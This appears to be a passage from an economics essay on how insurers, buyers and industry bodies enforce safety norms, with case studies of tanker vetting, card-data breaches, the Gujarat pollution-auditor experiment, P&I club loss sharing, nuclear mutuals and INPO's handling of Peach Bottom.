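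The oil companies instead share their reports, so a shipowner has to assume that any weakness the crew admits will reach most of its potential customers. This gives the crew good reason to keep quiet, and SIRE inspectors depend more on what they can see for themselves. Sharing reports works better for tankers, where much of the danger is visible in the equipment, than it would for a control room.

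### Compliant on paper

Two large American card thefts began at firms that had recently been certified as compliant. One was Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for about 250,000 businesses. Intruders broke into its corporate network at the end of 2007 and spent months working their way towards the payment system. An assessor certified Heartland as compliant in April 2008, while the intruders were inside its network. They later installed software that copied card details crossing the network. Visa and Mastercard alerted Heartland that autumn to suspicious activity on cards it had handled, and the company found the software in January 2009. Prosecutors later put the theft at more than 130 million card numbers.

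The retailer Target announced in December 2013 that thieves had taken details of about 40 million payment cards from its shops. Its chief executive said it had received its certificate in September, about two months before the attack. The thieves used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter Target's network, then reached the payment terminals in its shops. Target's security software flagged the malware, but staff did not act in time.

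The networks blamed the companies and defended the standard. Visa removed Heartland from its published list of compliant processors in March 2009, then restored it within a few months after a new assessment. A senior Visa executive said at the time that no breached company had yet been found to have been compliant when the breach happened. Visa and Mastercard also recovered money for the banks that had issued the stolen cards. Heartland agreed to pay up to about $60 million over Visa cards and $41 million over Mastercard cards, and Target's settlements were for up to $67 million and $39 million respectively.

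Visa's defence may well have been true, but it is weaker evidence that compliance protects merchants than it seems. After a theft, investigators examine a company's systems far more thoroughly than the yearly assessor did, and they already know where the thieves got in. The standard contains hundreds of detailed requirements, so they will nearly always find one that the company was breaking. To demonstrate this protection, Visa would have needed equally thorough investigations of similar companies that had not suffered a theft.

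For a network trying to enforce the standard, it makes little difference whether the assessor missed a fault or the company created one after the assessment, because the certificate is wrong in both cases when the network relies on it. But the two cases suggest different remedies. More frequent checks would catch a company that slips after its assessment, but wouldn't help much if the assessor is careless or lenient. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, whose company had hired its assessors, publicly blamed them and said their reports had been of no value.

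### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An assessor who fails clients may lose their business. Duflo and three other economists tested how much this matters in an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and boiler exhaust. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

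*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. This gap alone was reason to suspect that some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant could neither choose the auditor nor withhold the fee. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half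 of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, the auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for particulates, the fine solids in boiler exhaust. When the colleges measured a sample of the same plants, 59 percent were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because the plant then passes and the reading isn't suspiciously low.

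Across all pollutants, these auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new arrangement cut that gap by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

These results can be used to estimate d. Under the old arrangement, the colleges found that about 44 percent of plants' readings were over the limit. The auditors' reports concealed 29 percentage points of that, so they revealed only about 35 percent of the violations. Under the new arrangement, they revealed about 86 percent. These estimates are rough because they treat every difference as a hidden violation and ignore mistakes in the other direction. In the earlier tanker example, an owner with a second customer would do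 the maintenance only if d rose above 0.8, so a change as large as Gujarat's would have been enough.

Plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with independently paid auditors. Water pollution fell most clearly, by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement account for part of the overall difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1 percent of readings were capped.

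Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to pay for cleaner equipment.

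The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so they can't say exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. The other changes may depend on one another. For example, if plants had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would have kept winning business despite the repeat measurements.

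A court and a state regulator backed these audits, so the experiment is evidence about inspection more than about private enforcement. Classification societies and card assessors work much as Gujarat's old auditors did, since the firm they judge also chooses and pays them. SIRE is closer to the reformed version because the owner pays but an oil company picks the inspector. The card networks could plausibly assign assessors to large merchants and repeat a sample of their work. It would be harder to pay these assessors for accuracy, though, because two honest assessors may disagree about whether a network is safe, whereas a second laboratory can measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was false.

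## Why would a counterparty pay to make another firm safer?

Inspecting firms and turning customers away both cost money. In the model, a counterparty accepts these costs only if they are less than s × R, its share of the accident losses that enforcement avoids. An insurer takes on its share by contract, but an oil company's or card network's share depends on court rulings, network rules and public reaction after an accident.

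### Shipowners' clubs

A P&I club pays only part of a large claim itself. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, and the other clubs in the International Group pay the rest. In the policy year that began in February 2026, the club whose member had the accident pays the first $10 million, and all twelve clubs share the next $90 million (UK P&I Club, 2025). Reinsurers then cover claims up to $2.35 billion, except for a deductible that the clubs pay through Hydra, a company they own in Bermuda. A further $1 billion of reinsurance covers "overspill", the part of a claim above $2.35 billion.

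The clubs split the shared $90 million unevenly. For the part of a claim between $10 million and $50 million, each club's contribution depends on its tonnage, premium income and claims record, as the American Club explains. For the part between $50 million and $100 million, the club that brings the claim pays 7.5 percent itself, and all twelve divide the rest by tonnage.

Suppose a container ship causes $2.8 billion of damage, and its club has 9.5 percent of the Group's tonnage, which is Britannia's share in Georg Duncker's *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026). For simplicity, assume that the clubs divide all shared costs in proportion to tonnage, and that no earlier claim that year has used up any of Hydra's $103.6 million deductible.

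| Part of the claim | Claiming club | Other eleven clubs | Reinsurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $10 million | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million to $50 million | $4 million | $36 million | 0 |
| $50 million to $100 million | $8 million | $42 million | 0 |
| $100 million to $750 million | $10 million | $94 million | $546 million |
| $750 million to $1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | $750 million |
| $1.5 billion to $2.35 billion | 0 | 0 | $850 million |
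| $2.35 billion to $2.8 billion | 0 | 0 | $450 million |
| Total | $32 million | $172 million | $2,596 million |

The claiming club pays a little over 1 percent of the claim, and the twelve clubs together pay about 7 percent.

Above $3.35 billion the reinsurance runs out, and the clubs share the cost again and can charge their members an overspill call. A $4 billion claim would leave them another $650 million to cover. Spread over the 1,483 million gross tonnes in Georg Duncker's count, that is about 44 cents a tonne, or $44,000 for a ship of 100,000 gross tonnes. The actual formula uses each ship's liability limit under a 1976 treaty instead of its tonnage. The call also has a ceiling, which Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement* puts at a theoretical $8.9 billion. The clubs might not need to make the call at all, because they had nearly $6.8 billion in reserves in September, according to Gallagher's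 *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026*.

The $2.8 billion figure comes from an accident in March 2024, when the container ship *Dali*, insured by Britannia, lost power and brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. The ship's owner and operator tried to limit their liability to about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. In May 2026 they settled with the state for $2.25 billion, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Insurers have now reserved more than $2.8 billion for the accident as a whole. Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that no earlier claim had reached the overspill cover. One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, and the clubs covered the shortfall until it agreed.

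Britannia's share of the *Dali* claim stopped growing long before the total did. By the time it published its 2025 results, it had recorded its full net cost from the accident, although Worldports' *The Britannia Group's 2025 Results* described the total cost as still unclear. The club still had a bad year, with claims and expenses at 137.7 percent of premiums after reinsurance, and the rating agency S&P lowered its credit rating from A to A-. The accident wasn't the only cause, since Britannia also had an unusual number of claims between $1 million and $10 million.

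Clubs also pay for accidents they had nothing to do with. The Japan P&I Club had no casualty above $10 million in 2024/25, but it still contributed $19 million to the pool. Shipowners can bear the losses too. To cover a deficit, the American Club charged its members an extra 35 percent for the 2022/23 policy year, so an owner who had already paid $1 million owed another $350,000.

A club therefore has good reason to care about its members' safety, but more about medium-sized accidents than about catastrophes. If better maintenance of one ship removed a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim, the club would save an expected $100,000 a year. If it instead removed a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $2.8 billion claim, the club would save only $32,000 a year, although the expected damage avoided would be 28 times larger.

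The precautions that prevent small claims often prevent enormous ones too. Federal investigators traced the *Dali*'s blackout to a single loose signal wire. A ship that loses power is far more likely to scrape a quay than to destroy a bridge, so a club that checks wiring to avoid small claims will also avoid some enormous ones.

Reinsurers have much more at stake in a catastrophe. A specialist quoted in Howden Re's *The Baltimore Bridge settlement* says the large reinsurers and the companies that insure them are the most exposed. But their contracts are with the clubs, and a committee of the International Group divides the cost among types of ship based on each type's claims record, as Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) explains. The reinsurance rate for container ships rose from 72 cents a gross tonne in 2024/25 to $1.02 in 2026/27, adding about $30,000 a year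 for a ship of 100,000 gross tonnes. All owners of container ships in the Group pay the same rate, however well they run their ships, so the increase gives no single owner a reason to take more care.

### Nuclear operators

US law requires nuclear operators to pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 statute on nuclear liability, the damaged plant's own $500 million of liability cover pays first. If that is not enough, the owner of every reactor in the scheme owes a retrospective premium, an extra payment due only after a large loss. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the maximum as $158.0 million per reactor for each accident. For 95 reactors, that is $15.0 billion, or $15.5 billion with the first layer. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion. The law spreads the payments out,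 so an owner would pay at most about $25 million per reactor in any year.

If an accident does $2 billion of damage to the public, the plant's own policy covers $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $1.5 billion, at about $15.8 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same rate as everyone else, so this part of the scheme doesn't reward careful operators.

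It also gives each utility very little reason to act alone. A utility with one reactor would bear less than 1 percent of the $2 billion, so if it paid to make another company's plant safer, nearly all the savings would go to others. A body that acts for all the utilities, like NEIL or INPO, can count the whole $1.5 billion. This is probably why collective bodies do most of the monitoring in the nuclear industry.

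NEIL's members also owe retrospective premiums, in this case for damage to one another's plants. If losses exceed the mutual's funds, its board can charge each member up to about ten times that member's annual premium. Arizona Public Service, which owns 29 percent of the Palo Verde plant, has told investors that a single charge could be between $20 million and $30 million. But NEIL can build up reserves from ordinary premiums, so its members mostly pay for accidents in advance, while under Price-Anderson's second layer they pay only afterwards.

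### The *Erika* and Total

An oil company that charters a tanker usually has little legal liability for a spill. The Civil Liability Convention directs claims to the shipowner. It protects the charterer unless the charterer caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

The owner's insurer doesn't bear the whole cost either. P&I clubs limit their cover for oil pollution to $1 billion an accident (London P&I Club, *2026/27*, 2026), and the treaty limits the owner's liability according to the size of the ship. For the *Erika*, the limit was about €13 million. With the international compensation fund's contribution, victims could claim about €185 million. Companies that receive oil by sea finance the fund in proportion to the amount they receive. A large oil company therefore helps pay for other companies' spills, and it saves little on its contributions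 by vetting more carefully than its competitors.

Total lost this protection in the French courts. In 2008 a criminal court in Paris fined it €375,000 and held it jointly liable with three other defendants for about €192 million in damages. The judges faulted Total for accepting the *Erika* without properly considering its age and breaks in its technical management and maintenance. Total then paid about €170 million to the French state and most of the other claimants. In 2010 an appeal court upheld the conviction but ruled that the treaty shielded Total from the damages. France's highest court reversed the ruling on damages in 2012 because it considered Total's conduct reckless.

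The fine was trivial for a company of Total's size, but the damages were not. Total had also paid to pump the remaining oil out of the wreck. A charterer that vets ships carelessly might now have to pay for most of a spill, at least in France.

In these rulings, courts faulted Total over a check it had chosen to make, so an oil company might conclude that it would be safer not to inspect at all. Trout notes that insurers, similarly, sometimes offer fewer safety services because courts can hold them liable for the ones they provide. But oil companies kept vetting ships after the *Erika*, perhaps because a charterer that never inspected a 24-year-old ship could also seem reckless.

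Oil companies began vetting tankers because the public blamed them for spills. They had started years before the *Erika* sank, so fear of damages can't have been the original reason. After the *Erika*, campaigners called on French drivers to boycott Total's petrol stations, and few drivers could have named the shipowner.

### Who pays for card fraud?

Cardholders rarely pay for fraud. American law limits a credit card holder's liability to $50, and the networks usually waive even that. The bank that issued the card refunds the customer and then tries to recover the money. If the thief bought something online, the bank can usually recover it from the merchant through the acquirer, which is the merchant's bank.

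After a large theft of card numbers, the issuing banks also have to replace cards. In early 2014, American bank and credit union associations estimated that replacing cards after the Target theft had cost their members more than $200 million. Target later settled claims over Visa and Mastercard cards for up to about $106 million in total, so the banks recovered perhaps half of what they spent on new cards, not counting any fraud losses.

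Visa and Mastercard lose little directly when a thief uses a stolen card, but they need banks to keep issuing cards and customers to keep using them. Acquirers have more to lose, because they can't pass the network's charges on to a merchant that has gone bankrupt. So an acquirer has reason to check a merchant's security even when the network doesn't.

Payment networks have an unusual power to decide by rule who bears a loss. They used it in October 2015 to get American shops to accept chip cards. Until then, the issuing bank normally paid when a thief used a counterfeit card in a shop, so the shop, which chose the payment terminal, saved nothing by buying a safer one. Under the new rule, if a thief copied the magnetic stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the loss fell on the shop's acquirer, which normally passed it on to the shop. The issuing bank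 still paid if it had not put a chip on the card.

According to Visa, the number of American shops and other locations that accepted chip cards rose from about 390,000 in September 2015 to about 3.1 million at the end of 2018. It reported that by early 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three quarters at the merchants that had switched. That drop slightly overstates how much fraud chip cards prevented, because some thieves moved to merchants with older terminals.

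The Federal Reserve's payments fraud study, published in 2018, covered all merchants in the year of the change and the year after.

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| Online and other remote payments | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |

Fraud in shops fell by $0.77 billion, but remote fraud rose by more. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because American online retail sales grew by about 15 percent in 2016. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $3.91 billion, $0.66 billion less than the actual figure. On this rough estimate, fraud that moved online offset most of the improvement in shops.

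The effect of shifting losses to shops is hard to isolate. Visa had announced the change in 2011, so some shops and banks acted early, and banks were issuing millions of chip cards while shops were installing terminals. Remote fraud may also have been growing faster than online sales before 2015. Still, shops had been able to buy chip terminals for years, and most waited until they had to bear the losses.

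The networks did this without excluding anyone. A shop could keep its old terminal as long as it paid for the fraud, which might be sensible for a café that saw few counterfeit cards. In the model's terms, the rule made ignoring the norm more expensive for the firm, so the network could enforce it with a weaker threat. Online merchants already paid for most of the fraud on their sites, so the rule gave them no new reason to take care, and thieves who had worked in shops moved to their sites because of it.

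### Hostages of each other

A firm can also lose from another firm's accident if the public or a regulator blames the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this in his 1994 book on American nuclear power, *Hostages of Each Other*. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities realised that one badly run plant could turn the country against all of them, so even a utility that ran its own reactors perfectly could lose its business.

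These losses can be larger than any sum in an insurance contract. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies with no connection to Fukushima. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor normally runs 90 percent of the time and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour. A one-year shutdown would cost its owner about $315 million in sales, roughly twice the most it could owe under Price-Anderson for the accident that prompted the shutdown.

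Firms in other industries share less of their reputation than nuclear operators do. After the theft of card data from Target, shoppers could avoid Target and keep using their cards elsewhere. The *Dali* crash closed Baltimore's port for a time, but companies kept shipping goods in containers. After a nuclear accident, by contrast, people blame the technology, and governments can legally shut down every plant.

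A shared reputation also gives firms a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, Trout writes, the case began to expose damaging information about both companies, and other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. The settlement protected the industry's reputation, but it may have kept useful safety information from the public.

### Was sharing the loss enough?

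Nuclear operators already shared some of one another's losses before 1979. ANI covered their liability to the public, and Congress had added the retrospective premiums in 1975. Yet the operators had no body like INPO and did little to police one another.

The maximum retrospective premium was then $5 million per reactor, or a little over $20 million in today's money, compared with $158 million now. Three Mile Island, the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power, did not trigger it. Insurers paid about $71 million for liability claims and legal costs, all of it from the first layer of cover, according to ProgramBusiness' *Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. They paid another $300 million for damage to the plant, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion. The other operators received no bill under Price-Anderson, and their losses came from new regulation and public opposition.

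One of Trout's two explanations for the change after 1979 is ownership. ANI belongs to insurance companies, while NEIL is a mutual owned by the utilities it insures, which keep the savings when accidents become rarer. Members of a mutual also know their industry well, so they are harder to fool, and they can pressure a careless fellow member. Trout points out that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

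The other explanation is timing. A utility pays a retrospective premium only after an accident. If the chance of an accident large enough to trigger the full $158 million is one in a thousand each year, the expected cost is $158,000 a year per reactor, but a manager can easily ignore it because no bill arrives. NEIL charges its premiums every year, and the utility's board sees a higher bill if the plant does badly.

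The history doesn't fit either explanation very well. Trout writes that operators created no mutual until after Three Mile Island, but they had founded one for property insurance in 1973, and it collected premiums in advance. The mutual had no leverage over Three Mile Island, whose owner had bought property cover from a pool of insurers. But the utilities that did belong to the mutual had both of the incentives Trout describes, and it still did not lead to anything like INPO in the six years before the accident.

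The insurance link also can't be the reason the utilities founded INPO, because they set it up within months of the accident, before NEIL existed. INPO's evaluations only later affected what NEIL charged, which may have made INPO more effective.

ANI is also an awkward case because it is a stock insurer, yet it sends engineers into plants and charges more for those that do badly. Trout accepts that it makes a real effort, but it's hard to say how many accidents there would have been without it. Mutuals elsewhere may also have succeeded partly because of who joined them. Zachariah Allen's fire mutual, for example, accepted only mills that were already good risks, so it would have had fewer fires even if its inspectors had achieved nothing.

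Several other things changed in 1979, and we can't separate their effects by studying one accident in one industry. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also credits peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. The utilities could reasonably expect that if they didn't police themselves, the government would, and more harshly.

A simpler explanation is that operators had badly underestimated R. Before 1979, many of them thought a serious accident was so unlikely that bearing even a large share of the loss would have seemed to cost them almost nothing. They raised their estimate of the risk after Three Mile Island, although the accident hadn't changed anyone's insurance contract. Shops could easily see their own risk when chip cards came in, because counterfeit fraud happened every day and the charges appeared on their statements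 within weeks of the new rule.

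## Will a counterparty carry out its threat to exclude a firm?

An insurer or buyer may have leverage, good information and a reason to enforce, and still back down when it catches a firm breaking the norm. In the model, x is the chance that it excludes the firm. Backing down is tempting because an enforcer that excludes a firm loses business immediately, while most poorly maintained ships never spill oil.

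The oil company in the earlier example would bear a fifth of the loss from a spill, so hiring a neglected tanker instead of a sound one raises its expected loss by $0.1 million. Finding another ship normally costs $0.05 million, so the company refuses the neglected one. If tankers are scarce and finding another costs $0.15 million, hiring the neglected one is cheaper, even if the company's policy is to refuse such ships. It might still refuse for the sake of its reputation, because if hiring the ship led two other owners who work for it to neglect maintenance, its expected loss would rise by another $0.2 million. A company that hires hundreds of ships therefore has more reason to refuse than a trader with one cargo to move.

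An enforcer's rival may also accept the excluded firm, as happened with the sanctioned tankers. An enforcer that expects this has little reason to be the first to exclude the firm.

Large firms are particularly hard to exclude. Constellation, the biggest American nuclear operator, runs about a fifth of the country's reactors. Suspending it might cost INPO some $20 million a year in dues and would leave those reactors outside its inspections. Visa loses almost nothing by dropping a corner shop, but Target kept taking Visa cards after its data breach. Visa settled with Target for money, as MPR News' *Target reaches deal to settle breach claims with Visa* (2015) reported.

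### Penalties short of exclusion

All four regimes have smaller penalties that usually come first.

| Regime | Early steps | Stronger steps | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Private warning to the chief executive, earlier re-evaluation | Pressure from other utilities, letter to the board, higher premiums | Suspension from INPO, possible loss of NEIL's cover |
| P&I clubs | List of defects with a repair deadline | Higher premium or deductible, refusal of claims caused by the defects | Expulsion or refusal to renew |
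| Oil companies | Findings for the owner to answer | Refusal until the owner makes repairs | Lasting refusal to charter |
| Card networks | Deadline for the merchant to comply | Charges passed on by the acquirer | Termination and listing |

A counterparty is more likely to impose a small penalty than a large one, so a small penalty can deter a firm just as much. A $1 million surcharge that an insurer always imposes deters a risk-neutral firm as much as an exclusion that would cost the firm $10 million but that the insurer imposes one time in ten.

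Some of these steps also reduce moral hazard. The UK P&I Club can propose higher deductibles for members with bad claims records, so a careless owner pays more of each claim. Peer pressure costs even less. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO showed chief executives its ratings of one another's plants.

Oil companies can routinely refuse to charter a ship because the consequences are mild. The owner may lose only a voyage or two, and the company can usually hire another ship. INPO has no comparable sanction, because it can't exclude a utility for a few weeks and then readmit it.

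### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operated by Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo), went through most of INPO's steps between 1984 and 1988. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a letter that PECo's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining. They told PECo's chief executive and chief operating officer that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO held the next evaluation early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest possible rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". PECo's executives were so defensive at the closing meeting that INPO sent a special letter about their reaction. In April 1986 a small INPO team went back to check progress, and Pate met the two executives privately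 about a recent mistake with the control rods. That October, evaluators found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

The federal regulator, the NRC, was giving similar warnings. In June 1986 it fined PECo $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and its top staff official wrote to Everett. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately in November.

Late that year PECo hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the outsiders. The engineers tried to get PECo's managers to deal with the operators' conduct, and when that failed they went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, after confirming initial reports that operators were sleeping on duty, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down.

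PECo interviewed staff and contractors and collected seven inches of paper. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room. One recalled a time when only one person was there while the reactors were running, and another when everyone in the room was asleep. INPO asked to see this material in December 1987. PECo refused at first, but its chief operating officer agreed to share it after a long telephone call in which Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

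By then INPO blamed PECo's headquarters for the plant's problems, while PECo's recovery plan concentrated on the operators. In August Pate told a committee of PECo's board that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and probably wouldn't. In September the chief operating officer told Pate that a consultant had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems began at headquarters, and that he had told PECo so weeks earlier. INPO evaluated the plant again that month and gave it another 5. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, Everett asked why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

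In a letter to the board dated January 11, 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that PECo had removed the plant manager, shift supervisors and operators from their jobs, but that apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also criticised PECo for adding layers of outside monitors, which he thought would make its own managers feel less responsible.

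Pate asked PECo to send copies to the plant's co-owners, the NRC's leaders and NEIL, the property insurer. NEIL should already have known about the poor evaluations, because it had made access to INPO's reports a condition of insurance, and in November 1984 PECo had authorised INPO to send them.

PECo forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29. Austin resigned on February 3, according to testimony by Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Everett also left his post that year. A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that Joseph Paquette was chief executive by September, though it doesn't explain the change. In August the NRC announced a $1.25 million fine for PECo. Its staff had also proposed penalties for individual operators (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The first reactor did not restart until 1989.

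### Private or public power?

INPO warned PECo for more than two years before the shutdown, but operators still slept on duty. INPO never suspended the company, and Pate mentioned no threat by NEIL to withdraw cover, even after the plant received the lowest rating. Suspension and loss of insurance, the strongest private penalties, therefore seem to have played no part in this case.

The NRC's early steps failed too. At the prices used earlier for a one-year shutdown, two reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each would lose about $630 million in sales a year if shut down. The $200,000 fine, about $600,000 in today's money, equaled about eight hours of those sales.

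The shutdown was different because PECo needed the NRC's permission to restart. The NRC's chairman, Zech (1988), wrote that the NRC would not allow a restart until it was satisfied that the public was safe. In September 1987, four months before Pate's letter to the board, the NRC had also rejected PECo's attempt to blame the plant's staff. Government power therefore forced PECo to change, and the NRC would probably have demanded new management even without INPO.

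INPO may have had more influence over how soon the executives left. No one at the top of PECo had lost their job during ten months of shutdown, but Austin resigned 23 days after Pate wrote to the board. The directors perhaps found criticism from the industry's own organisation harder to dismiss. The letter also quickly became public, and state officials added to the pressure by using it to demand hearings on the restart. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, so giving them to the regulator was a serious penalty in itself.

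### Stopping firms from escaping to a rival

P&I clubs have agreed on how they may compete for one another's members. Under the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023), a club that wants to insure another club's ship must first ask for the owner's record. If the owner won't allow the old club to release it, the new club can't accept the ship. An owner therefore can't hide a bad claims history by switching clubs.

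The agreement also limits price cuts. A new club can offer a lower premium for the policy year starting on February 20 if the owner commits to the move by the previous September 30, provided the premium is not "unreasonably low". After September 30, the new club normally can't charge less than the old club's quote in the first year. Either club can take a dispute to a panel of three. Each side appoints one member, and the third must be independent of both. If the panel finds the old club's quote unreasonably high, the new club can charge less.

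A club that breaks these rules loses most of the other clubs' help with claims on that ship for two years. If the ship then caused a $100 million accident, the club would have to pay the whole amount. A club with Britannia's share of tonnage would ordinarily pay about $22 million.

The limit on price cuts does not apply if the old club refuses to quote, so another club can then charge the owner whatever it likes. But if the old club quotes a careless owner a very high premium late in the year, its rivals can't undercut it unless the panel objects. The rules therefore support higher premiums better than they support exclusion, which gives clubs a reason to quote a high premium instead of turning an owner away.

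Leaving a club can also be expensive. Claims may take years to settle, and members owe a share of the cost for every year they belonged. A departing owner can settle this debt early by paying a release call, which ends the duty to contribute further except towards the very largest claims. The UK P&I Club set its release call for 2024 at 15 percent of premium or more, so an owner paying $1 million a year would have owed at least $150,000 for that year. The owner can offer a bank guarantee instead. Under the UK P&I Club's *Rules 2023* (2023), the club can also charge release calls when it cancels a member's insurance.

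A club can't easily use release calls to punish a particular owner, because it has to publish the percentage and apply it to all members in similar circumstances. A careful owner who moves for better service has to pay the charge, as does a careless one.

Card networks share information about merchants that acquirers have dropped, which makes it hard for those merchants to switch to another acquirer. An acquirer that drops a merchant for a serious reason must promptly add the merchant and its main owners to Mastercard's MATCH list, so that the owners can't avoid the listing by opening a new company. The entry normally stays for five years, but Mastercard can remove it earlier if the acquirer confirms that the merchant now meets the data standard.

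Other acquirers may still sign a listed merchant, but most don't want to. This makes the first acquirer's threat more believable, because a customer it loses by enforcing the standard is less likely to go to a competitor.

### Competition law and the P&I clubs

Rules that stop careless shipowners from finding cheaper insurance stop careful ones too. European Voice, a Brussels newspaper, described the clubs' arrangement as a "no-poaching" agreement. European regulators exempted it from competition law in 1985. They began another review in the 1990s, during which a Greek shipping organisation complained about the clubs.

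The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* found that the clubs' rules restricted price competition. The clubs insured about 89 percent of the world's tonnage and faced little outside competition. The rules also applied to costs that the clubs did not share. At the time, each club paid the first $5 million of a claim itself, and claims within that limit made up 82 percent of the total by value.

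The Commission nevertheless allowed the rules for another ten years. It estimated that an insurer needed to cover more than half of world tonnage to offer the $4.25 billion of cover then available, so the clubs had to work together. No club would share claims with a rival that used the arrangement to undercut it. The Commission accepted that a rule covering only the shared costs would be less restrictive, but thought it unworkable. Insurers judge a ship's crew training and safety measures subjectively, so a club could shift part of the estimated risk between shared and unshared costs and cut its price anyway. The clubs did agree to compete on their administrative costs.

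The Commission recognised that release calls could discourage owners from moving. It accepted them because departing owners owed part of the old claims, and could offer a guarantee or challenge the amount.

The exemption expired in 2009, and the Commission opened a new investigation the next year. It closed the case in August 2012 because the evidence was "not sufficiently conclusive" to confirm its concerns, according to its *Antitrust* (2012). The clubs amended their agreement afterwards, and Insurance Insider's *P&I clubs to amend rules despite abandoned EU probe* reported speculation about an informal deal. In 2019 the clubs shortened the limit on price cuts to 12 months, as the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group publishes a revised Agreement* (2019) explains, but did not change the rules on release calls.

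The Commission permitted these rules because they helped the clubs share claims, and each club still decides for itself whether to insure an owner. Competitors that agreed to refuse an unsafe customer would need a different defence, and so would suppliers that agreed to refuse an AI developer.

### Genesco's suit against Visa

Contract law can limit financial penalties. Between December 2009 and December 2010, thieves broke into the payment systems of Genesco, an American shoe and hat retailer. In June 2011 Visa charged Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, the two banks that processed Genesco's card payments, $5,000 each. In January 2013 it charged them another $13.3 million, and eWeek reported that the banks took the money from Genesco's accounts.

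Genesco sued Visa that March. It had no direct contract with Visa, so it relied partly on Wells Fargo's right to challenge the charges, which it said the bank had transferred to it. Genesco claimed that it had complied with the card data standard throughout and that Visa had broken its own contracts with the banks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Genesco Wins One, Loses One in Its Case Challenging PCI DSS Fines*, 2013). It also argued that the charges were penalties, which California courts may refuse to enforce if they bear no reasonable relation to the actual loss. Genesco said Visa's internal documents supported this argument (Dissent, *Visa's fines are punitive, not compensatory*, 2013).

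In July 2013 the judge refused to dismiss two of Genesco's claims and accepted that the charges might be unenforceable. In November he declined to rule for Genesco before the two sides had exchanged more evidence. In the three months to July 2016, Genesco recorded a $9.0 million gain from settling litigation over the break-in. If the settlement was with Visa, as seems likely, Genesco recovered about two thirds of the charges. The settlement left open whether the charges were enforceable.

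A penalty equal to the loss deters too little when some violations go undetected. If a network discovers only half of them, it has to charge about twice the loss for the average penalty per violation to equal the loss. A court that limits the charge to the actual loss would therefore weaken the network's threat, unless the network became better at detecting violations.

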